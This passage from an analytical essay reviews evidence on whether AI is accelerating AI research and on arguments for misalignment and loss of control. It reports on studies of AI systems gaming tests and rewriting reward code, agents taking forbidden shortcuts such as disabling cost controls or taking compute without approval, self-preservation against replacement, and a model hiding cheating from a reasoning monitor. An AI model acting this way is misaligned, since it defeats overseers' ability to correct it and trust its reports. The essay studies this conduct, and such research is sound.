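Much of the evidence from late 2026 concerns the speed of AI progress. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that horizons on mainly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models now reach horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks whose answers a computer can check.

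Judgement is improving less evenly. METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Choosing what to investigate is part of research, so if people have to keep making such choices, research input will not rise in proportion to S.

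A time horizon is not enough to calculate r, because r compares the growth of software with the growth of the inputs to it, and spending, staff and computing power all rose over the same period.

OpenAI published a different measure, pretraining loss, on 22 November. Developers first train a language model to predict text (pretraining), then improve it with other methods, such as rewarding successful answers (reinforcement learning). Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. OpenAI's chief scientist argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that this measure is key to understanding AI progress and that developers should base shared safety standards on it.

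*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. On its scale, loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. One might expect such a bend if AI had begun to speed up its own development, but there are ordinary explanations too. The LessWrong user gw (2026) points out in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that its president described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, the bend came from delayed human work and unused computing power taking effect together.

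The measure may also contribute to the curve's shape. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that Toby Ord suspects the shape is an artefact of measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts it. OpenAI took its test data from its own code and acknowledges that the sample is small.

Loss also doesn't capture anything that happens after pretraining. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index (Lorica, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, 2026). The trend in capability indices did not change slope when the trend in OpenAI's loss did. In a lightly reviewed note on 5 December, METR offered as a possible explanation the hypothesis that models differ in how well they use a longer answer (Techkoll, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026).

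OpenAI's figures could help estimate r if the company also published the computing power and research effort behind each model. By themselves, the figures show that pretraining improved quickly in 2026.

### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

Evidence that AI causes some of the progress bears more directly on the loop. METR's staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). Including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change, and tentatively credits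 AI with about 80% of the current acceleration.

Outsiders can't check that last figure. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The arrival of reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering, could also explain much of the public record. A recent addition to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a pseudonymous blogger's running LessWrong thread, notes that OpenAI's models also began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's change came a year later and may have had the same cause. Epoch AI likewise found that progress on three of four capability measures sped up around the arrival of reasoning models, when AI agents were too weak to have caused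 the speedup.

Code output is a poor guide to how much AI speeds up research. By the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers were adding eight times as many lines a day, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's estimate. Models improve through better methods and more computing power, so if only the methods improve faster, they must improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Researchers also need experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that, or four to nine times. Cotra then allows for ideas becoming harder to find and arrives at roughly tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelvefold.

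If this is right, making researchers ten times faster has only doubled the pace of progress. The agreement with the staff's figure is weak support, because Cotra assumed how important experiments are, and people are poor judges of their own productivity.

None of this shows that r is above 1, because a loop with r below 1 can also double the pace of progress. By the same calculation as for the company that bought chips, complete feedback multiplies software growth from outside inputs by 1/(1 − r), which is 2 when r is 0.5. If outside inputs grew at a steady rate, progress would settle at the new pace with r below 1 but keep accelerating with r above 1. Nostalgebraist's explanation also predicts a single increase in pace. Another year or two of Anthropic's figures, together with its spending on chips and staff, could therefore distinguish an accelerating loop from the alternatives.

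Cotra writes that Anthropic seems to have passed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its safety policy, defined as progress at twice the earlier rate, with AI as a plausible cause. This is a sensible trigger for precautions because people can observe it in time to act, but a company can cross it with r well below 1.

### The argument against the six tests

The research loop does better on the six tests than it would have in 2013, when nobody had estimated r for AI software.

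| Test | AI research loop, late 2026 |
|---|---|
| 1. Measurable threshold | Partly, r = 1 is clear but people disagree about how to count research input |
| 2. Evidence for each link | Partly, AI speeds up some research but has not taken over all of it |
| 3. Measured below the threshold | Partly, the estimates of r run from below 1 to well above it |
| 4. Omitted processes sought | Yes, including chips, training time and scale-dependent algorithms |
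| 5. Transfer justified | Weakly, from human researchers with growing computing power to AI researchers with a fixed supply |
| 6. Risky predictions | Partly, forecasters have predicted the size of the speed-up but seldom what would count against r above 1 |

The third result is less reassuring than it looks, because nobody knows which side of the threshold AI research would be on if AI systems did all of it, and the only full test is to let them do it. Fermi, by contrast, could tell that k was below 1 in a given pile and measure how it changed with each layer.

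On the fifth test, nobody has observed the situation that the argument describes. AI researchers might have a higher r than human researchers because they can share everything they learn, or a lower one because copies of one model may pursue the same ideas. A company could estimate r better by giving one research problem a fixed amount of computing power, varying the number of AI researchers working on it, and recording how quickly the gains shrink.

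Some forecasts of AI progress can be tested, and at least one has proved wrong. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress in 2026 by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3. METR's central estimate for Anthropic was well above that range. METR also saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, though Anthropic redacted this part of the analysis as well. The evidence justifies taking an r above 1 seriously but does not establish it.

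### From fast progress to catastrophe

Even if r is above 1 and software improves a thousandfold in two years, a disaster would require several further steps. The improvement must extend beyond tasks that a computer can check, to abilities such as planning and persuasion. It must also have effects outside the laboratory, where factories and clinical trials add their own delays. Finally, someone must use the systems to do great harm, or the systems must pursue harmful aims of their own, and the people in charge must fail to prevent the harm. Whether AI systems would have such aims is a separate question with its own evidence.

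Fast progress makes the last of these failures more likely, because it leaves less time to notice a problem and correct it. If three years of progress happen in one, a system that takes six months to test for safety will be as outdated by the end of the test as it would have been after a year and a half at the earlier pace.

People can also slow the loop deliberately. Pachocki proposes that each company commit to limits on measures such as loss, and not pass a limit until it can understand and monitor its models well enough. In reply, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), published the company's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan agreed that AI must not improve itself without human oversight, but warned that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning. A company held to a limit on loss could therefore keep improving its models through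 reinforcement learning.

A low r would not make AI safe. At r = 0.7, software could still improve a thousandfold in a decade, and harmful systems could arrive gradually. Good did not equate an intelligence explosion with catastrophe. He called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention people would ever need to make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

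## AI arguments about misaligned goals and loss of control

Good's condition that the machine be docile is the subject of a second AI argument. Developers don't write a modern AI system's aims into it. They train the system by adjusting it until it does well on examples, and it may end up pursuing aims they did not intend, which is called misalignment. The argument for catastrophe has three premises:

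1. Training can give a system unintended aims.
2. Many different aims make it useful to gain power and avoid shutdown.
3. A capable enough system could act on such aims despite people's efforts to stop it.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) discusses a longer version of the argument by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. It has six premises about the years up to 2070: (1) building powerful AI systems that act on plans will become affordable; (2) people will have strong incentives to build them; (3) aligned systems will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use; (4) some misaligned systems will seek power over people; (5) this power-seeking will grow until humanity is disempowered; and (6) that disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe. Someone can accept the first two premises and reject any of the others.

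### The supposed threshold

The critical quantity is a system's ability to resist correction. If a weak system misbehaves, people notice and retrain it or switch it off. A system strong enough to resist could keep the money, computers or influence it gained and use them to gain more.

A simple model shows why good behavior below this threshold might be uninformative. Suppose a system would succeed in escaping control with probability p. Success is worth G to it and failure costs it L. If it weighs its chances, it tries only when p × G is greater than (1 − p) × L, which means when

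p > L/(G + L)

If the system would lose nine times as much from failure (L) as it would gain from success (G), it behaves well until its chance of success (p) reaches 90%. Until then, its record looks the same as that of a system with harmless aims. But nobody knows whether trained systems weigh their chances this way, or what G and L would be, so the formula gives no usable number.

The main theoretical works don't define the threshold in measurable terms either. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) comes close to describing a threshold. Tarsney finds some truth in the idea that power is useful for most goals, but thinks it is more useful for predicting the behavior of agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. He does not say how high that chance must be.

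Self-copying would be easier to measure. Let k be the average number of new copies that each running copy of a system sets up before people shut it down. If k were above 1, the number of copies would grow. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviews two studies of self-copying that reached opposite conclusions. Neither study showed a system getting through a realistic series of obstacles without human help. This measure would miss a system that gained influence inside a company without copying itself.

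### Why many goals might call for power

In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that advanced systems would tend to develop the same drives whatever their final goals. *Institutional AI* (2026) lists drives such as self-improvement, self-protection, acquiring resources and keeping goals unchanged. A system can't pursue a goal after people switch it off, and extra resources help with most goals. Bostrom developed the idea in 2012, and philosophers call it instrumental convergence.

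Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) turned part of this reasoning into theorems in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*. Suppose an agent can either shut down or stay on and settle permanently in one of three other states. Each of the four outcomes carries a different reward, and the agent picks the one with the highest reward. There are 24 ways to assign four rewards to four outcomes. Shutdown gets the highest reward in six of them, so the agent stays on in the other 18. With 99 alternatives to shutdown, it would stay on in 99% of assignments.

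They define the power of a state s as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible sets of rewards:

Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

V(s) is the total future reward under the best plan, and R(s) is the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer affect. The number γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight of each step relative to the step before. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 1/2, because the agent can only get the reward of that state. If the agent can stay where it is or move permanently to one other state, the power is 2/3, which is the average value of the larger of two such numbers.

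The general result compares two actions. If the first leads to all the options of the second, apart from a relabelling of states, and perhaps to more, then under certain conditions the first is better under at least as many rearrangements of the rewards as the second is. "Most" in these theorems refers to a count of rearrangements, so it doesn't mean that most systems people build will behave this way.

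The proofs assume a finite number of states and an agent that always knows which state it is in and acts optimally. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that most real tasks hide some information and that trained systems are rarely optimal, even when they are superhuman, but they expect their main conclusions to hold more widely. They conjecture, but do not prove, that optimal agents would gather resources at other agents' expense, and they make no claim about when large-scale power-seeking might become plausible.

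### Why the theorems don't describe trained systems

Thorstad's most important objection is that a trained system has one set of aims, so how it would behave if those aims were rearranged is irrelevant. Forecasters could predict behavior from the theorems if training picked aims at random from all the rearrangements. But developers are trying to produce particular aims, so forecasters need evidence about which aims training actually produces.

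Thorstad also shows that the result depends heavily on how one counts states. His example replaces the single shutdown state with a "Dreamland" of ten harmless states, in which the agent can count sheep but never leave. With three states outside, Dreamland contains the best outcome in 10 of every 13 assignments. If the theorems predict real behavior, developers could make agents safe by telling them about Dreamland. But if a sensible agent would see that counting sheep is much like being switched off, then the number of states is not a good guide to what it would do.

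Thorstad also objects that agents do not pursue everything that would be useful to them. Money would help him with many goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. To cause a catastrophe, AI systems would have to pursue power so strongly that they would disempower humanity to get it, which is a much stronger tendency than avoiding shutdown.

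These objections are sound if the theorems are read as forecasts. But the theorems still rebut the claim that only a machine with human instincts would seek power, because power can be useful to an agent with no instincts. Experiments are needed to determine whether trained systems seek power for that reason.

### From gaming a test to wider misbehavior

Simple systems often learn something their trainers did not intend. Thorstad describes an agent that was rewarded for seeing fewer unwatered tomatoes and learned to put a bucket over its head. Another agent learned to open chests with keys, but when researchers moved it to a place full of keys, it collected keys and ignored the chests.

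Reward hacking means exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored. Uuk and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which Carson Denison and colleagues trained language models on tasks that were increasingly easy to game. Some models then rewrote the code that calculated their reward, which they hadn't been trained to do. This happened in under 1% of trials, but two kinds of corrective training failed to eliminate it. The training sequence was artificial, so applying the result to commercial models requires assuming that ordinary training offers similar opportunities to game the scoring.

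*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on cheating that spreads between AI agents without further training. The experiments involved 20,111 agents running six commercial models. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code always failed. The instructions forbade tricks for passing the tests and required agents to report a task they could not complete. The table gives results for OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, the model used in most of the experiments.

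| Situation | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| In a team, before seeing any teammate's work | 33% |
| After seeing only honest work | 4% |
| After seeing a cheat marked as accepted | 94% |
| After an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat in nearly every case | 34% |

The 33% was due to one sentence telling teams that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When lone agents received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

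Agents that had seen a cheat accepted were more likely to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation: 70% did, compared with 32% of agents that had not seen one. The gap was smaller when a fresh agent took over with only written notes, at 39% compared with 32%.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the latest code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. The share of cheaters among the other agents grew from 11% to 30% over three more rounds, or about 1.4-fold per round. This rate does not cleanly measure k, because most of the early cheating had other origins (the planted cheater's six neighbours made up only 3% of the other agents) and agents that had cheated once could cheat again. Warnings from honest agents kept the final share to 12%. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

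The experiments show that results for a model working alone may not hold even for the same model working in a team. They don't show that the models had acquired a new goal. Vaid suggests that the agents took acceptance as permission or learned a working method from the shared record.

### Do models seek power?

In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) gave ten models seven realistic computing tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. In one task, a team was about to run out of cloud-computing credits, and the model could take some from another team without the required approval. In a second task, the model could disable the cost controls that were about to end a training run. The researchers changed one condition at a time and checked what each model had done to the files and settings.

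Models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 trials, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 never took it. The rate was 4 in 210 when the official procedure was available and the shortcut was forbidden, and it rose to 37 in 210 when the researchers blocked the official procedure. Telling models that the task was critical made no difference. When the shortcut was allowed, models took it about 8% of the time if it helped with the task and 0.5% of the time if it didn't.

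That last comparison is good evidence that usefulness affects what models do, as the second premise requires. But the shortcuts were useful for the tasks people had assigned, and the models usually tried the official route first. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no direct evidence that the models were coherently planning against users' interests.

Other tests have produced very different rates. In *SysAdmin*, Azarm and Wei (2026) had models administer a simulated computer system and estimated that they sought power unprompted in 0 to 5% of cases, depending on the model. The test detected power-seeking every time when models were told to seek power, so the low rates were not due to an insensitive test. In *SurvAIval*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) found self-preservation in 26.4% of episodes across 15 models. The situations affected the agent itself, such as handing its work to a replacement,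 and the study counted attempts to delay or reverse a restriction as well as attempts to prevent shutdown.

In the SurvAIval tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest rate of self-preservation, 64%, and the newer Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest, 4%, so self-preservation does not simply rise with capability. The difference may come from better training or from a better ability to recognise tests. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found clear signs that a model suspected a test in only 11 of their 1,680 transcripts, though a model may suspect one without writing it down.

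| Experiment | What it shows | What one must assume about far more capable systems |
|---|---|---|
| Denison and colleagues, 2024 | Gaming tasks can lead to tampering with rewards | Ordinary training offers similar temptations |
| Vaid | Cheating spreads by example | Serious harm would spread as easily as a coding trick |
| Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues | Models break rules more when it helps | They would do so for aims of their own, over long periods |
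| Azarm and Wei | Models rarely seek power unprompted | They would still refrain if they could succeed |
| Zhang and colleagues | Some models often protect themselves | They would persist against determined opposition |

### Could a system escape control?

The third premise has the weakest experimental support. Uuk and colleagues rated 19 studies on eight properties that might contribute to loss of control, including deception, self-preservation and self-copying. Three of them independently judged whether each study measured what it claimed to measure, covered enough of the property, and applied outside the laboratory. No study scored well on the last criterion. The team concluded that loss of control was "weakly plausible", which describes the strength of the evidence, not the probability of loss of control.

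The studies covered models released up to mid-2025. AI has become much more capable since then, so a 2025 model's failure to copy itself or recognise a test is weak evidence that current systems would fail too. Uuk and colleagues also point out that the most convincing test of the most dangerous abilities may be one that no responsible researcher would run. The forecast of harm from mirror bacteria has the same problem.

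Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, notes that arguments for a sudden loss of control usually don't spell out the physical steps to catastrophe. This omission isn't always a flaw, since a beginner can expect to lose to a chess grandmaster without knowing which moves will do it. But the beginner's expectation rests on how often grandmasters beat beginners, and there is no such record for AI systems against governments and companies. Chin separately treats gradual loss of control, in which many systems displace human workers until people have little influence left, without any single system having to defeat its overseers.

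### The dispute over probabilities

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that nobody can justify a figure for the chance that AI will cause human extinction. Forecasters can base a probability on a set of similar past events, called a reference class. For human extinction from AI, forecasters have proposed animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, but neither shows whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

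The alternative is to derive a probability from a theory, as astronomers do for asteroids. Nobody has recorded an impact large enough to threaten civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small ones and can use them to work out how quickly impacts become rarer as their energy increases. Data from nuclear tests, together with some physics, indicate how large an impact would raise enough dust to darken the sky and ruin agriculture worldwide. Combining the two gives a probability for an impact of that size. For AI, the main unknowns are technological progress and governance, and Narayanan and Kapoor see no comparable theory of either.

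The remaining basis for a forecast is personal judgement. In a forecasting tournament in late 2022, the AI experts' median estimate for extinction by AI before 2100 was 3%, while the forecasting specialists' median was 0.38%. Few participants changed their minds after months of debate, though the organisers paid them for persuading others. Track records can't show which group is right. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that, under a common scoring rule, it would take about 100 million forecasts to show that a forecaster who never gives any event less than a 1% chance, but is otherwise perfect, is worse than a perfect one.

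Defenders of these estimates reply that nobody can avoid forecasting. An official who calls a risk negligible has made a forecast too, and listeners will disagree about what "negligible" means. People also have to forecast other events that lack a close precedent. For example, the estimated chance on the forecasting site Metaculus that Russia would invade Ukraine rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February 2022, two weeks before the invasion.

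Giving probabilities for nearer events can also let evidence affect a dispute about the distant future. Suppose Ann thinks extinction by AI is fairly likely, and Ben thinks it almost impossible. Ann gives an 80% chance that within five years an AI system will evade its developer's controls and cause serious damage, while Ben gives this a 1% chance. If this happens, the evidence favours Ann's view of AI by 80 to 1, and if it doesn't, the evidence favours Ben's by about 5 to 1 (99% against 20%).

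This is a good reason to publish estimates, but it doesn't answer the objection about policy. Ann could be right about the incident and wrong about extinction, which would require several further steps. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that help across a wide range of risk estimates, which fits the cost rule in the section on evidence. They also say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. That claim is also a forecast about extinction from AI, and it has no better reference class than the forecasts they reject.

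### What an informative model would need

Some researchers split the question into steps. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* turns Carlsmith's argument into a series of probabilities that users can set and multiply. The estimates of researchers who reviewed his report imply a median risk of 9.15%, but they vary enormously. Such variation is almost inevitable because multiplying compounds the differences at each step. Six steps at 50% each give 1.6%, six at 70% give 12%, and six at 90% give 53%.

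The resulting number is only as reliable as the evidence for each step. In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) consider what a formal model would have to include to provide such evidence. They examine the claim that virtually any goal, pursued to the extreme, would lead to human extinction, but take no position on whether it is true. They also do not address how much optimisation would cause extinction, which would be the threshold.

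They start with an analogy. Bob says that Alice's rocket will miss the Moon because the Moon will have moved. A model with a stationary Moon can't test this argument, however well it describes the rocket. For the AI argument, they derive these conditions:

- Concepts such as "human" and "harm" must be built from simpler parts. If the system just chooses between buttons marked "help" and "harm", the model ignores how hard it is to specify what people want.
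- The system must be able to change or dismantle almost anything in its surroundings.
- Human extinction must be a possible outcome.
- The system must have at least one way around restrictions, such as persuading others, copying itself, tampering with the restrictions or exploiting something its designers didn't know about.
- The modellers must have tried to represent the real world.
- Experts must be able to find the best strategy for a given goal and prove that it is close to optimal.

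The small worlds in Turner and colleagues' examples meet the last condition but not the first two. Their states have no parts, so an agent can move between states but can't take one apart for resources. The real world meets every condition on the list except having a provable best strategy.

Kovarik and colleagues worry that each condition makes a model harder to analyse, and that a model meeting all of them might be too complex to solve. Experiments are the obvious alternative, but they may require building the powerful systems in question. If both approaches fail, current scientific methods could fail to detect a real danger.

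Researchers might split the AI problem into independent parts and study each with a simpler model. Fermi's group did something similar when it measured neutron losses one at a time. The approach worked because neutron absorption in graphite doesn't depend on what the experimenter is trying to find out. The parts of the AI problem may be harder to separate. For instance, a system that is good at deception could distort measurements of its aims.

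Splitting the problem also doesn't reveal dangers that nobody has thought of. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dark Speculation* that people can't yet list everything that could go wrong with advanced AI. They propose that one team write detailed disaster scenarios while insurance underwriters independently estimate the likelihood and cost of each. This would make the search for omitted processes more systematic, but the underwriters would still have to guess many of the probabilities.

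### Mechanisms that could keep AI safe

People who expect AI to remain under control also rely on mechanisms, such as training. Developers reward models for following instructions, so models may acquire the aim of following them. Thorstad adds that strange lessons like the key collector's should become rarer as systems train on a broader range of situations. When he asked the older model GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that the model understood the objection, which is weaker evidence than good behavior would be. Many of the agents in Vaid's experiments cheated despite instructions not to.

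Models that behaved well when they had a chance to misbehave, such as Claude Opus 5.5 in Vaid's tests, provide better evidence. But Vaid cites another 2026 study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so a good result in one setting may not hold in another.

The other mechanism is gradual deployment, in which developers release systems in stages and correct problems as they appear. Suppose each generation of models brings 10 new kinds of misbehavior, and developers eliminate 80% of the existing kinds before the next generation arrives. The total settles at 10/0.8, or 12.5. If the misbehavior is hard to detect and developers eliminate only 5%, the total settles at 200. Correction can therefore work well overall while hard-to-detect misbehavior remains.

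Training can make faults harder to see. Vaid describes a 2025 experiment in which researchers penalised a model whenever a monitor found signs of cheating in its written reasoning. Under strong training pressure, the model kept cheating but stopped revealing its intentions. Kovarik and colleagues argue more generally that repeated correction gives a system a new target to optimise, human approval, which it could learn to win without doing what people want.

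The six tests apply to both sides.

| Test | Loss of control | Safety through training and correction |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Measurable threshold | No, nobody has quantified the ability to resist correction | No, nobody has said how reliable correction must be |
| 2. Evidence for each link | Partly, models break rules but have not been shown to escape determined control | Partly, some models behave well in tests, but their aims are unknown |
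| 3. Measured below the threshold | Partly, tests give rates of misbehavior but not the distance to the threshold | Partly, developers can count the faults they find but not the ones they miss |
| 4. Omitted processes sought | Partly, researchers have studied training and team effects, but the routes to catastrophe remain vague | Partly, researchers have found that training can teach concealment |
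| 5. Transfer justified | Weakly, from short artificial tasks to powerful systems | Weakly, from systems that people can correct to systems that might resist |
| 6. Risky predictions | Few, since good behavior fits both hidden and harmless aims | Few, since optimists can treat each failure as one more fault to correct |

Both sides could do better on the sixth test. If training gives models the goal of complying, misbehavior should become rarer with each generation, even where models have evidence that nobody will notice. If training only makes them cautious, misbehavior should decline under observation but persist elsewhere. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues already run their tasks with and without monitoring, so researchers could repeat the comparison on each new generation. They would need tests that models can't distinguish from real work, which will become harder to design as models improve.
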